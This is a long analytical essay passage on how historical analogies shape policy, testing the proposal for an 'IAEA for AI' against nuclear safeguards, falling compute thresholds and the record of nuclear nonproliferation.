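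People can carry over bad solutions too. In another of the experiments, students had to work out for themselves how the general might take the fortress. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups down one road in succession, ten later proposed spreading the rays out over time, against three of the other 21. That can't work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. (The students may not have believed in it, since the instructions told them to include ideas they had rejected.)

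### Irrelevant reminders

Even a detail with no bearing on a decision can bring a precedent to mind. In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) gave 42 political science students an invented international crisis and asked what the United States should do. Different versions contained incidental reminders of the Second World War or of Vietnam, and these changed what the students recommended.

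Gilovich found much the same effect in experienced professionals as in students. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional player in the same position. The samples were small and nothing real depended on the ratings, so the results show that such comparisons can affect a judgement, but not how often they affect real policy.

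Government decisions offer some support. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) summarises work by the historian Ernest May, who found that policymakers often rely on the first comparison that occurs to them and don't test whether it applies. In a well-known case, the American government decided in 1976 to vaccinate against swine flu with the 1918 pandemic in mind. In the debate about AI, words such as "proliferation", "arms race" and "safeguards" could work like Gilovich's reminders, bringing nuclear history to mind before anyone has asked whether AI spreads the way nuclear weapons do.

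### Vietnam in 1965

When President Lyndon Johnson's government decided in 1965 to send large numbers of American troops to fight in Vietnam, officials compared the situation with several earlier ones. Drawing on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, Khong argues in *Analogies at War* that these comparisons helped them decide and were not just a way to defend the decision afterwards.

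In his theory, decision-makers use an analogy for six tasks. They use it to define the situation, judge the stakes and find a possible policy, and then to judge whether that policy is likely to succeed, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong. The table applies the six tasks, in simplified form, to the Korean War and shows how a supporter of an IAEA for AI might use them.

| Task | Korea as a guide to Vietnam | The IAEA as a guide to AI |
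|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A communist north is attacking the south | A dangerous technology is spreading |
| Judge the stakes | Other countries could be next | A disaster could cross borders |
| Find a policy | Send troops | Send inspectors |
| Judge its chances | Good, because South Korea survived | Good, because few states have built the bomb |
| Judge its morality | It is right to defend a victim of attack | It is fair to share benefits in return for restraint |
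| Identify the risks | China may enter the war | A state may run a secret programme |

One comparison supplies all six answers, which helps explain its appeal to people who have little time and poor information. But some of the answers can be right even if others are wrong. For example, AI could cause a disaster across borders even if inspectors had little chance of preventing it.

Three comparisons matter most in Khong's account. Korea suggested escalating gradually, because American troops had saved the south but China had joined the war after they advanced towards its border. More force could therefore bring more enemies. Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, warned against concessions. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communists defeated the French in 1954, suggested that the United States might lose in Vietnam as well. According to the summary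 of the argument in *Analogies at War*, Korea and Munich overshadowed this last warning. Khong blames familiar habits of mind, including that people rely on surface similarities and tend to ignore evidence against a comparison once they have adopted it.

Surface similarity can't be the whole explanation, however. If it were, Dien Bien Phu should have had more influence than Korea, because the French had fought in the same country, against the same movement, only eleven years before. Direct experience may explain more. Blair and colleagues note that leaders are especially likely to cite events they lived and governed through, and Korea had been an American war.

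### Reasons or excuses

A simpler explanation of why Johnson's officials preferred Korea to Dien Bien Phu is that they had already decided to fight. On this view, leaders choose a policy for other reasons and then look for a precedent that makes it sound wise.

The way people use analogies in public fits this view quite well. Spellman and Holyoak recall that before the 1991 war, supporters of attacking Iraq talked about Hitler and opponents talked about Vietnam. We would expect this division if people chose the precedent to match the policy, but also if the precedent had persuaded them, so we can't tell from the division alone whether the precedent or the policy preference came first.

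The main strength of Khong's study is its use of private records, which are better evidence than speeches because officials have less need to impress the public in them. But officials also have to persuade one another in private. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, compared the Egyptian president, Nasser, with Hitler in a private letter to President Eisenhower because he wanted American support. Interviews have a different weakness, since people who remember a decision years later may give better reasons for it than they had at the time.

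A more useful test is whether the analogy explains details of the policy that a general wish to act doesn't. Officials who only wanted to fight in Vietnam could have chosen a much heavier attack at the start. Fear that China would intervene, as it had in Korea, would explain why they held back and escalated step by step, which supports Khong's view. This evidence isn't conclusive, because China borders Vietnam and officials could have feared its intervention without thinking of Korea. Record, who examined the influence of Munich and Vietnam on American decisions since 1945, also believes that analogies played a significant part in both making and carrying out policy.

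The two views can both be true of the same person. A minister may settle on a policy partly because of an analogy, and then repeat the analogy in public because it persuades people.

### How much analogies persuade the public

Blair and colleagues used three survey experiments, with 1,166, 1,809 and 1,469 American adults, to measure how well historical analogies persuade. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published a version of the study as *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026). Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's response to it. In some cases the president justified the response with a historical analogy, and in the control he gave no reason. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, whether he had chosen the best strategy. The first two experiments compared five analogies with the control.

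| Crisis in 2030 | President's response | Analogy | Effect on confidence in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | Strong military action | Munich | Increase |
| China builds a base in Panama | Naval blockade | Cuban Missile Crisis | Increase |
| Mass killing of the Rohingya in Myanmar | Military intervention | Bosnian War | Increase |
| Nuclear crisis with Iran | Limited strike on nuclear sites | Vietnam War | Not significant |
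| Nuclear crisis with Iran | Limited strike on nuclear sites | Philippine–American War | Not significant |

Across all three experiments, an analogy raised the average rating by 0.2 points. The share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Most effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for people who do and don't generally favour military force.

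The researchers think the Vietnam and Philippine analogies failed because the president cited them as reasons not to overthrow the Iranian government, and they gave no direct reason for the limited strike he had chosen. If the same is true of AI, a critic who points to an old treaty's failure may weaken the case for a new one without winning support for an alternative. The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, so it remains a guess.

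The third experiment is the best test of whether analogies have any special power to persuade. It used the Taiwan crisis again, but added a president who relied on his gut feeling and another who relied on experts in the Defense and State Departments. Both gave much the same reason that the Munich analogy implies, that China would go on to seize more land. The analogy persuaded people more than gut feeling did (p = 0.034), but there was no detectable difference between the analogy and the experts (p = 0.413). Much of the 7.4-point effect may therefore come from offering any considered reason, since the president in the control version offered none.

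People also thought better of a president who used an analogy. Ratings of qualities such as competence, intelligence and knowledge of history rose by 14.2 percentage points, almost twice as much as belief that the policy would succeed (7.8 points). Belief that the policy's benefits outweighed its costs rose by 5.8 points. The sense of a moral obligation to act rose by 4.6 points, but this effect was significant only for Munich. An adviser who calls for "an IAEA for AI" might likewise seem knowledgeable about history whether or not the comparison is sound.

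Other expectations had less support. The researchers predicted that a past failure would persuade people more than a past success. To test this, they described the Bosnian intervention as a success in one version and as a failure, because it came too late, in another. They found no evidence of a difference. They also found no clear evidence that a famous war persuades people more than an obscure one, which is a little surprising if analogies work by reminding people of something they know.

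Blair and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research had, on balance, found weak effects or none. In Chile, for instance, a comparison of police brutality with repression under the Pinochet dictatorship increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to support it. The new results are a good reason to think that analogies can persuade, at least about foreign crises. But the experiments didn't vary how well the past case fitted, so they don't show whether people can distinguish a good analogy from a bad one.

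### Experiments on descriptions of AI

Studies of AI have mostly tested broader descriptions. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Others read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity (the "Pandora's box" frame), and the rest read both sentences or neither. Participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or menacing machines from films, or no picture. The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

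Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. The gap is statistically significant but small, and neither figure differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read neither sentence. Pictures had no significant effect on their own, but had a small, significant effect in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with virtual assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening sentence came with the film machines. Since a warning about the end of humanity changed opinion so little, a single mention of nuclear weapons seems unlikely to transform it. But people who hear a comparison for years may respond differently from people who read one sentence, and in 2020 few participants had used a chatbot like today's.

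The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of several metaphors, including AI as an amplifier, a credit score and a rigged game. In a pilot survey, 250 people read a plain definition of AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and their understanding improved, which suggests a comparison isn't always needed. But everyone in the pilot read some version of the definition, so part of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice. The institute's main survey experiments, with 7,867 adults, covered what AI is and the bias within it, not which institution should govern it.

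People also have their own metaphors for AI. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 12,000 of them from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted them into 20 groups. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human they made AI seem, accounted for about 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% of the variation in their willingness to use it. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less. This was not an experiment, so the distrust may have led to the metaphor rather than the other way around.

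None of these three studies tested the nuclear comparison, or a comparison with any other past institution. Anyone who believes the nuclear comparison has swayed opinion about AI is extrapolating from results about foreign policy, where the president defended a specific action in a crisis. A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could describe the same inspection agency to everyone, then tell one group that it resembles the IAEA, tell another that experts recommend it, and give a third only the reasons it might work.

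### Precedents that suit their advocates

Critics often charge that companies and governments choose whichever precedent serves their interests, and there is plenty of reason to suspect this. Hassabis, who runs an AI laboratory, wants a regulator modeled on the industry-funded FINRA. Altman compares AI to electricity, and many electricity companies are monopolies. OpenAI proposed an IAEA for AI, which would have taken years to negotiate, and a company could support it without facing new rules in the meantime. The United States, which leads in frontier AI, has rejected global governance, while the leaders who called for an international institution mostly govern countries with much less of the AI industry to lose.

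These facts show that the advocates have something to gain, but not that they chose the precedent for that reason. OpenAI, Sunak and Guterres all backed the IAEA comparison, though their interests were quite different. The IAEA is famous and comes easily to mind, which explains their agreement at least as well as self-interest does. An advocate who changed precedents whenever the old one became inconvenient would be better evidence of self-interest.

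Even apparent examples of this need care. Amodei called for an FAA for AI in the same month that Anthropic objected to the government's restrictions on two of its own models. An aircraft maker can support the FAA and still think that a particular order to ground its planes is a mistake. The objection therefore doesn't show that Anthropic likes strict regulation only in theory, as a critic might conclude. Amodei was also asking for a power that could stop his own company's products. That would be odd if he cared only about avoiding regulation, but less odd if he expected the rules to burden smaller rivals more.

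Suppose we did know that an advocate had chosen a precedent out of self-interest. How much should that lower our confidence in it? A simple calculation helps, again with invented numbers. Say that we start out thinking a precedent has a 0.4 probability of fitting AI. A disinterested historian would recommend it with probability 0.6 if it fits and 0.2 if it doesn't. After the historian recommends it, the probability that it fits is

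(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67.

A company that profits from the precedent might recommend it with probability 0.9 whether it fits or not. Its recommendation is then not evidence either way, and the probability that the precedent fits stays at 0.4. We should ignore the endorsement, but we have no reason to think worse of the precedent because of it.

The exception is a company that would benefit from a regulator that doesn't work. Such a company might recommend the precedent with probability 0.9 if it fits badly and only 0.5 if it fits well, so its support would lower the probability that the precedent fits well to about 0.27. This may be what critics mean when they complain about industry-funded watchdogs. To support this complaint, they would have to show that the company would gain from a weak regulator and that a body of this kind is likely to be weak. They can show that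 such a body is likely to be weak only by looking at how similar bodies have performed, not by examining the company's motives.

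## Nuclear inspection as a model for monitoring AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An international authority would oversee every project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test systems against safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model. Companies would begin applying the rules voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Developers of less capable models would need no licence. OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use could make such oversight workable.

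Three weeks later Guterres told reporters that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, though only member states could create one (United Nations, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He liked the IAEA's technical knowledge and its having some regulatory functions, "even if limited". The limits are considerable, since the IAEA verifies what states do with nuclear material, while national regulators license reactors and can shut them down. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that Altman has also suggested an AI counterpart to one of these regulators, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The authority OpenAI proposed would do both jobs, so the IAEA is a precedent only for the inspections.

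### How the IAEA keeps track of nuclear material

Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which requires the government to declare all the nuclear material in the country and its location. The government also gives the IAEA the design of each facility, including its layout and how material moves through it. For a new facility, the first information is due as soon as the government decides to build. Inspectors compare the design with the building and can return to check for changes until the facility closes permanently.

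The next step is accounting. Each site keeps books on its material, much as a bank does on money. For a given period,

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. According to NEI Magazine, a trade publication on nuclear power, inspectors count separate items such as fuel assemblies, measure some of their properties, and compare the results with the operator's records and the state's declaration. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because inspectors can't count them.

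The IAEA judges how serious a shortfall is by comparing it with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The table gives this amount for each material, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, and how quickly the IAEA aims to detect a sudden diversion. These detection goals, from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, can be longer in a state where the agency has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

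| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

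Even as designed, the system has gaps. A state that already has plutonium metal could finish the parts for a weapon in 7 to 10 days, while the IAEA allows itself a month to detect a diversion. Inspectors choose which items to check so as to have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where they want high assurance, but only 20% where they accept low assurance.

People also disagree about the quantities. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the US Energy Department uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded and says any change to its figures is politically charged. The 25 kg figure for highly enriched uranium appeared in the IAEA's first glossary in 1980 and has not changed since.

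Inspectors can't watch every store all year, so they leave equipment behind. They put cameras in areas that hold used fuel and seals on parts of reactors, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. The IAEA treats a damaged seal as a possible anomaly and has to find an explanation, though the damage doesn't prove that anyone took anything.

The IAEA has over 275 inspectors, who make more than 3,000 inspections and related visits a year. They check stocks and equipment and take environmental samples, a measure listed by the US Department of Energy (2021). A few particles of uranium on a wall can reveal work that a state hasn't declared.

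The original agreements concentrated on declared sites, and several states built secret ones. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the agency depends partly on tips from national intelligence services to find such places. States can refuse the protocol. In November 2026 the IAEA's board approved a text for Saudi Arabia that allows visits at short notice, but only to declared sites, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog chief*.

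Each year the staff report their conclusions to the Board of Governors, a rotating group of member states. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (2016), for example, invites the Board to take note of the findings and authorise the release of a public statement. The IAEA can't force a state to comply, but the Board can refer a case to the UN Security Council if it finds that a state has broken its agreement.

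The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers have much lighter obligations. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States accept safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements, and can withdraw material from safeguards, as NEI Magazine reports. They offered their commercial plants for inspection to ease other countries' fears that those countries' own nuclear industries would be put at a disadvantage by it. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, are both among the five. An IAEA for AI that inspected their frontier developers would therefore be doing something that the IAEA has never done to either country's weapons programme.

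### Pairing chips with uranium

Most people who use nuclear safeguards as a model for monitoring AI treat the advanced chips used to train frontier models as the counterpart of nuclear material. The rest of the analogy follows from that choice.

| In nuclear safeguards | In AI | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Radiation that inspectors can measure |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | A narrow range of products |
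| Significant quantity | Compute needed for a dangerous model | An amount that stays the same |
| Diversion of material | Undeclared training | Material that goes missing |
| Seals and cameras | Mechanisms on chips that record their use | Long practical experience |
| Particles of uranium in samples | Electricity use and heat | Evidence of what the facility makes |
| Finished bomb | Weights of a dangerous model | An object that is in only one place |

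Inspecting AI chips would be easier in some ways than inspecting nuclear material. Chips are separate items and can carry serial numbers, so inspectors would not have to estimate quantities, as they do with nuclear powder left in a pipe. They would also already know some of the ways to cheat. A state can borrow material from another site for the day of an inspection, or replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, and a company could do the same with chips.

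Diversion of nuclear material is a weaker analogy for undeclared training. When someone diverts plutonium, the remaining stock no longer matches the records. A company can train a forbidden model without removing any chips, so inspectors who count them before and after will find nothing wrong.

A chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like uranium itself, because it makes the product and is still there afterwards. The closest nuclear offence to misusing chips may therefore be using a declared plant to make undeclared material, which the IAEA also looks for. But its inspectors can measure the uranium that enters and leaves a plant. A data centre takes in electricity and data, and it may train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips computed as well as how many there are.

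Nuclear material accounting works worst for model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. Suppose a developer declares one copy of a dangerous model and a thief secretly makes another. The opening and closing stocks are both one, and the developer has recorded no receipts or shipments, so the amount unaccounted for is zero even though the model has been stolen. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

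Klyman and Piliero point out that, unlike AI models, reactors, centrifuges and nuclear fuel are hard to move across a border unnoticed. They add that people can cheaply remove a model's safety restrictions by training it a little further on dangerous data. Nuclear safeguards include no method for monitoring a material that anyone can copy.

### Which preconditions the critics deny

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that AI lacks the physical bottleneck that inspection needs. Nuclear weapons need special materials, and tiny traces of these can expose a secret programme. AI is mostly software, and companies design it for mass use. They conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI.

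They acknowledge, however, that training can require supercomputers and heavy investment, which is a physical bottleneck of a kind. Their argument is therefore strong against tracking finished models but much weaker against monitoring training. Their second objection is that in 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons do.

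Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that a political precondition is missing, because states act together against a global threat only once they agree on what it is and that it is credible. He thought nobody had yet established a credible way AI could destroy the world. States still had no general agreement in late 2026, when 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an international institution but the United States and China did not join them.

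Nuclear history supports Stewart less clearly than he suggests. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, thinks it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. She notes that several people who shaped early nuclear policy didn't believe they could stop it, and that governments took more than a decade after the war to set up the IAEA. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he also wanted to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to shape the new world order. So governments may support the same institution for different reasons, before they agree about the danger.

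AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that its owners can keep from others. It describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel whose members control materials that nobody else can get without them. The closest equivalent in AI is compute. TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, while Nvidia dominates chip design. But there were reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make their own.

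Inspectors could monitor chips without restricting who owns them, just as the IAEA inspects dozens of countries that own nuclear fuel legally. Many companies could own the chips, but inspectors would need them to declare what they have. Smuggling is a problem for inspection because smuggled chips go undeclared.

*AI Frontiers* makes another point that may be more damaging to the analogy. A country's first nuclear bomb transforms its position in the world even if the design is old and crude, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The IAEA can define a significant quantity of nuclear material because there is a first bomb to prevent. AI has no obvious equivalent. The usual substitute is an amount of compute, but the level of capability that a given amount corresponds to changes every year.

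### A threshold that moves

California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which models it covers. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Reaching the threshold in that time would take about 29,000 chips. If each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, the data centre would draw about 41 megawatts, as much as a town, and would be hard to hide.

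The number falls as researchers learn to get the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table shows how the number would fall if that rate continued.

| Time | Operations for the same capability | Chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
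| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 6.8 megawatts |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |

After two years, the power demand is no more than that of a large office building, so tracking energy use, as OpenAI suggested, would reveal much less. A developer who trained for a year instead of 100 days would need only about 220 chips, and faster chips would reduce the numbers further. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the same capability would need just 3,200 chips after two years.

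If the plutonium needed for a bomb fell at this rate, the significant quantity would drop from 8 kg to 1.3 kg after one year and about 220 grams after two. By Moore's reasoning, the IAEA would then have to inspect about 36 times as often. Skilled designers can make a bomb with less plutonium, but the physics of a chain reaction sets a minimum, whereas nobody knows the minimum compute for a dangerous AI model.

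A defender of the threshold could reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so by the time 800 chips can train today's frontier model, it will be well behind the new frontier. This reply is good if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, as in a race to superintelligence, but poor if it comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. That ability remains dangerous when better models appear, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

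A threshold of 10^26 operations is now too high even for frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Inspectors who looked only for runs above the threshold would have missed them. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders can't reliably estimate the figure. Anthropic still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it may make more sense to monitor all of a developer's chips than the operations in any single training run.

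Baker writes that regulators should ideally keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. At the press conference where he praised the IAEA, Guterres warned that norms set today in fast-moving areas would probably be out of date tomorrow. An agency modelled on the IAEA would have to revise its threshold every year, whereas the IAEA has left its comparable figure unchanged for decades. Each reduction would also add sites to inspect, since far more organisations own 800 chips than own 29,000.

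OpenAI's proposal allowed for a threshold based on capability instead of compute, and the company observed that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year. Inspectors would then test what a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models by agreement with developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN member states should not have the same assurance. But a developer that trains a model in secret won't submit it for testing. The agency would still have to find the hidden data centre, which becomes harder as training requires fewer chips.

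### Whether inspectors could check the chips

Baker reviewed the nuclear record and is more optimistic than the critics. Baker considers only training on very large numbers of specialised chips, and only checks that use mechanisms built into those chips. Each chip would keep a record that inspectors could later use to check whether it had taken part in a forbidden training run. For each main obstacle, Baker asks whether a nuclear agreement succeeded despite an obstacle at least as great.

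Secrecy is one obstacle, because companies and armed forces would worry that inspectors might steal designs or data. But nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Hosts escorted the inspectors and covered the warheads so that nobody could study them. Baker also cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case since 1970 of the agency leaking confidential safeguards information.

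Cost is another obstacle, but Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspection or less, provided the rules cover only work that needs a great deal of compute. The lack of precedents for AI is less of a problem than it seems, because nuclear inspection also began on a small scale. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

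The agreements between Washington and Moscow may be better precedents for AI than the IAEA. They required two rivals to inspect each other's most sensitive equipment, as the United States and China would have to do.

Baker's optimism depends on preparations that nobody had completed in 2023. Engineers would have to find cheap, tamper-resistant ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up at least a small inspection system they could later expand. Baker also thinks states are probably less willing to accept costly checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, because they don't yet give AI security the same priority.

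Taking the obstacles one at a time is a fair way to use a precedent because it shows how governments dealt with each, but it doesn't show that they could overcome all of them at once. The cost estimate also assumes that ordinary chips can't be used to evade the rules and that dangerous training stays in large data centres. If 800 chips are enough for dangerous training, inspectors will have many more places to visit.

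Other researchers borrow less from nuclear policy. Hatz includes Sastry and colleagues (2024) among those who adapt its logic of input control, or governing a resource that developers can't do without. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits this purpose better than data or algorithms because it is easier to detect, count and withhold.

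This lesson is limited, so it needs fewer preconditions than a copy of the IAEA. For example, a government could require chip makers to report their sales without a new international agency or a treaty that every country signs. But the lesson still depends on dangerous models needing large numbers of chips, so the fall from 29,000 to 800 weakens this lesson as much as it weakens the larger proposals. Chip controls might give governments a few years to prepare. *AI Frontiers* similarly concedes that export controls delay competitors but don't stop them permanently.

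### The line between peaceful and military use

Klyman and Piliero also object that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while AI has none. A power plant can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. To prevent the spread of weapons, the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. But an AI system that helps scientists design a medicine might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

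Röhrlich replies that people had to negotiate the nuclear lines too. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where the line lay. States also settled for the controls they could agree on, even when stricter ones would have been harder to evade.

The nuclear deal that the United States and Saudi Arabia planned in 2026 supports her argument. Experts criticised it for not barring Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel, which Klyman and Piliero class as military activities. But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the inspection terms "very satisfactory", according to The Times of Israel. The boundary for highly enriched uranium, 20% uranium-235, is also open to argument, as specialists still debate how useful material just below it would be for building a bomb.

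The lack of a natural line therefore doesn't rule out an agreement on AI, but negotiators would have a harder task than those who negotiated nuclear agreements. Inspectors can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample, and uranium enriched to 90% is as suitable for a bomb now as it was in 1957. Engineers can also count the operations used to train a model, but if efficiency keeps improving, 10^26 operations will produce a more capable model next year than they do today. By the time enough countries had ratified a treaty with that threshold, developers might need only a small fraction of that compute to train the models it was meant to cover.

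## How well nuclear control worked, and what that record can prove

People who want an IAEA for AI usually assume that treaties and inspectors controlled nuclear weapons well. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* disputes this. According to the Russian translation in Minval, an Azerbaijani news outlet, the essay argues that people who use the nuclear analogy credit the nuclear order with successes that are still disputed and may not last. It accepts history as a starting point for AI policy but not as a template.

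The nuclear order has a good reputation because only nine countries have nuclear weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But treaties and inspectors deserve credit only if things would have gone worse without them.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade. Nine have them today. That is 6 to 16 fewer than he warned of, but the difference alone is not enough to establish how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA achieved.

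However, Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he wanted support for a ban on nuclear tests. Forecasts at the time also relied heavily on which countries could build a bomb, and many countries that could build one never did. Kennedy also didn't get the full ban he wanted. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets would accept three. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check. The forecast still didn't come true, so either it was too high or something other than a full test ban held down the number of nuclear states.

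The pace at which countries built the bomb is a better measure. Six did so in the 25 years before the NPT took effect in 1970 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Israel), and four have done so in the 56 years since (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea). The pace fell from about one country every four years to one every fourteen. We would expect this if the treaty worked, but also if the countries that most wanted a bomb already had one by 1970.

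### Why countries stopped, or didn't

The histories of individual countries are better evidence of causes than the totals. The *Foreign Affairs* essay attributes much of the restraint to superpower pressure, cost and domestic politics. The table lists the essay's explanations for six countries alongside the role of the treaty and the inspectors.

| Country | What happened | Main reason | Part played by treaty and inspection |
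|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Gave up an early programme in the 1970s | American pressure and protection | Seoul's formal promise, which Washington could hold it to |
| Taiwan | Gave up an early programme, for good in 1988 | American pressure and protection | Small; a Taiwanese scientist had told the CIA about the work |
| Sweden | Dropped its plans in the 1960s | Cost | Little, because the NPT was not yet in force |
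| South Africa | Built six bombs, then dismantled them | Change at home as apartheid ended | The IAEA checked the dismantling afterwards |
| India | Tested a device in 1974 | Determined to have a bomb | None; India never joined the NPT |
| North Korea | Left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | Determined to have a bomb | Inspectors caught a false declaration but couldn't stop the programme |

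In all six cases, the country gave up the bomb mainly for reasons other than inspection. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence. It threatened to end military support if they continued their weapons programmes, and offered security guarantees and access to its market if they stopped. Few countries have that much influence over another, and the United States had much less over North Korea.

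India's 1974 nuclear test counts against the bargain behind the IAEA, in which countries get peaceful nuclear technology if they renounce weapons. The plutonium in the device came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. A programme for sharing AI in return for promises about its use could fail in the same way.

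North Korea shows that inspectors can do their work well and still fail to prevent a bomb. In 1992 the IAEA analyzed samples and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The agency asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. North Korea tested a bomb thirteen years after refusing, so other governments had plenty of warning but found no way to stop it.

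These six cases probably understate the treaty's effect, because each country had a weapons programme or serious plans for one. The treaty may have helped most in countries that never got that far. A government that trusts its neighbours not to build a bomb has less reason to build its own, and a programme that nobody starts leaves no records for historians to study. But countries that don't want a bomb are also the most likely to sign a treaty against it. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore overstate the treaty's effect, and nobody can correct precisely for either problem.

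Superpower pressure and inspection worked together, because Washington could press an ally harder when that ally had signed a promise and inspectors could report on it. The essay says that the order depended on cooperation between the nuclear powers and on their willingness to use force. An AI agency would need similar backing. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) think the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from third countries. They doubt that major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would mean.

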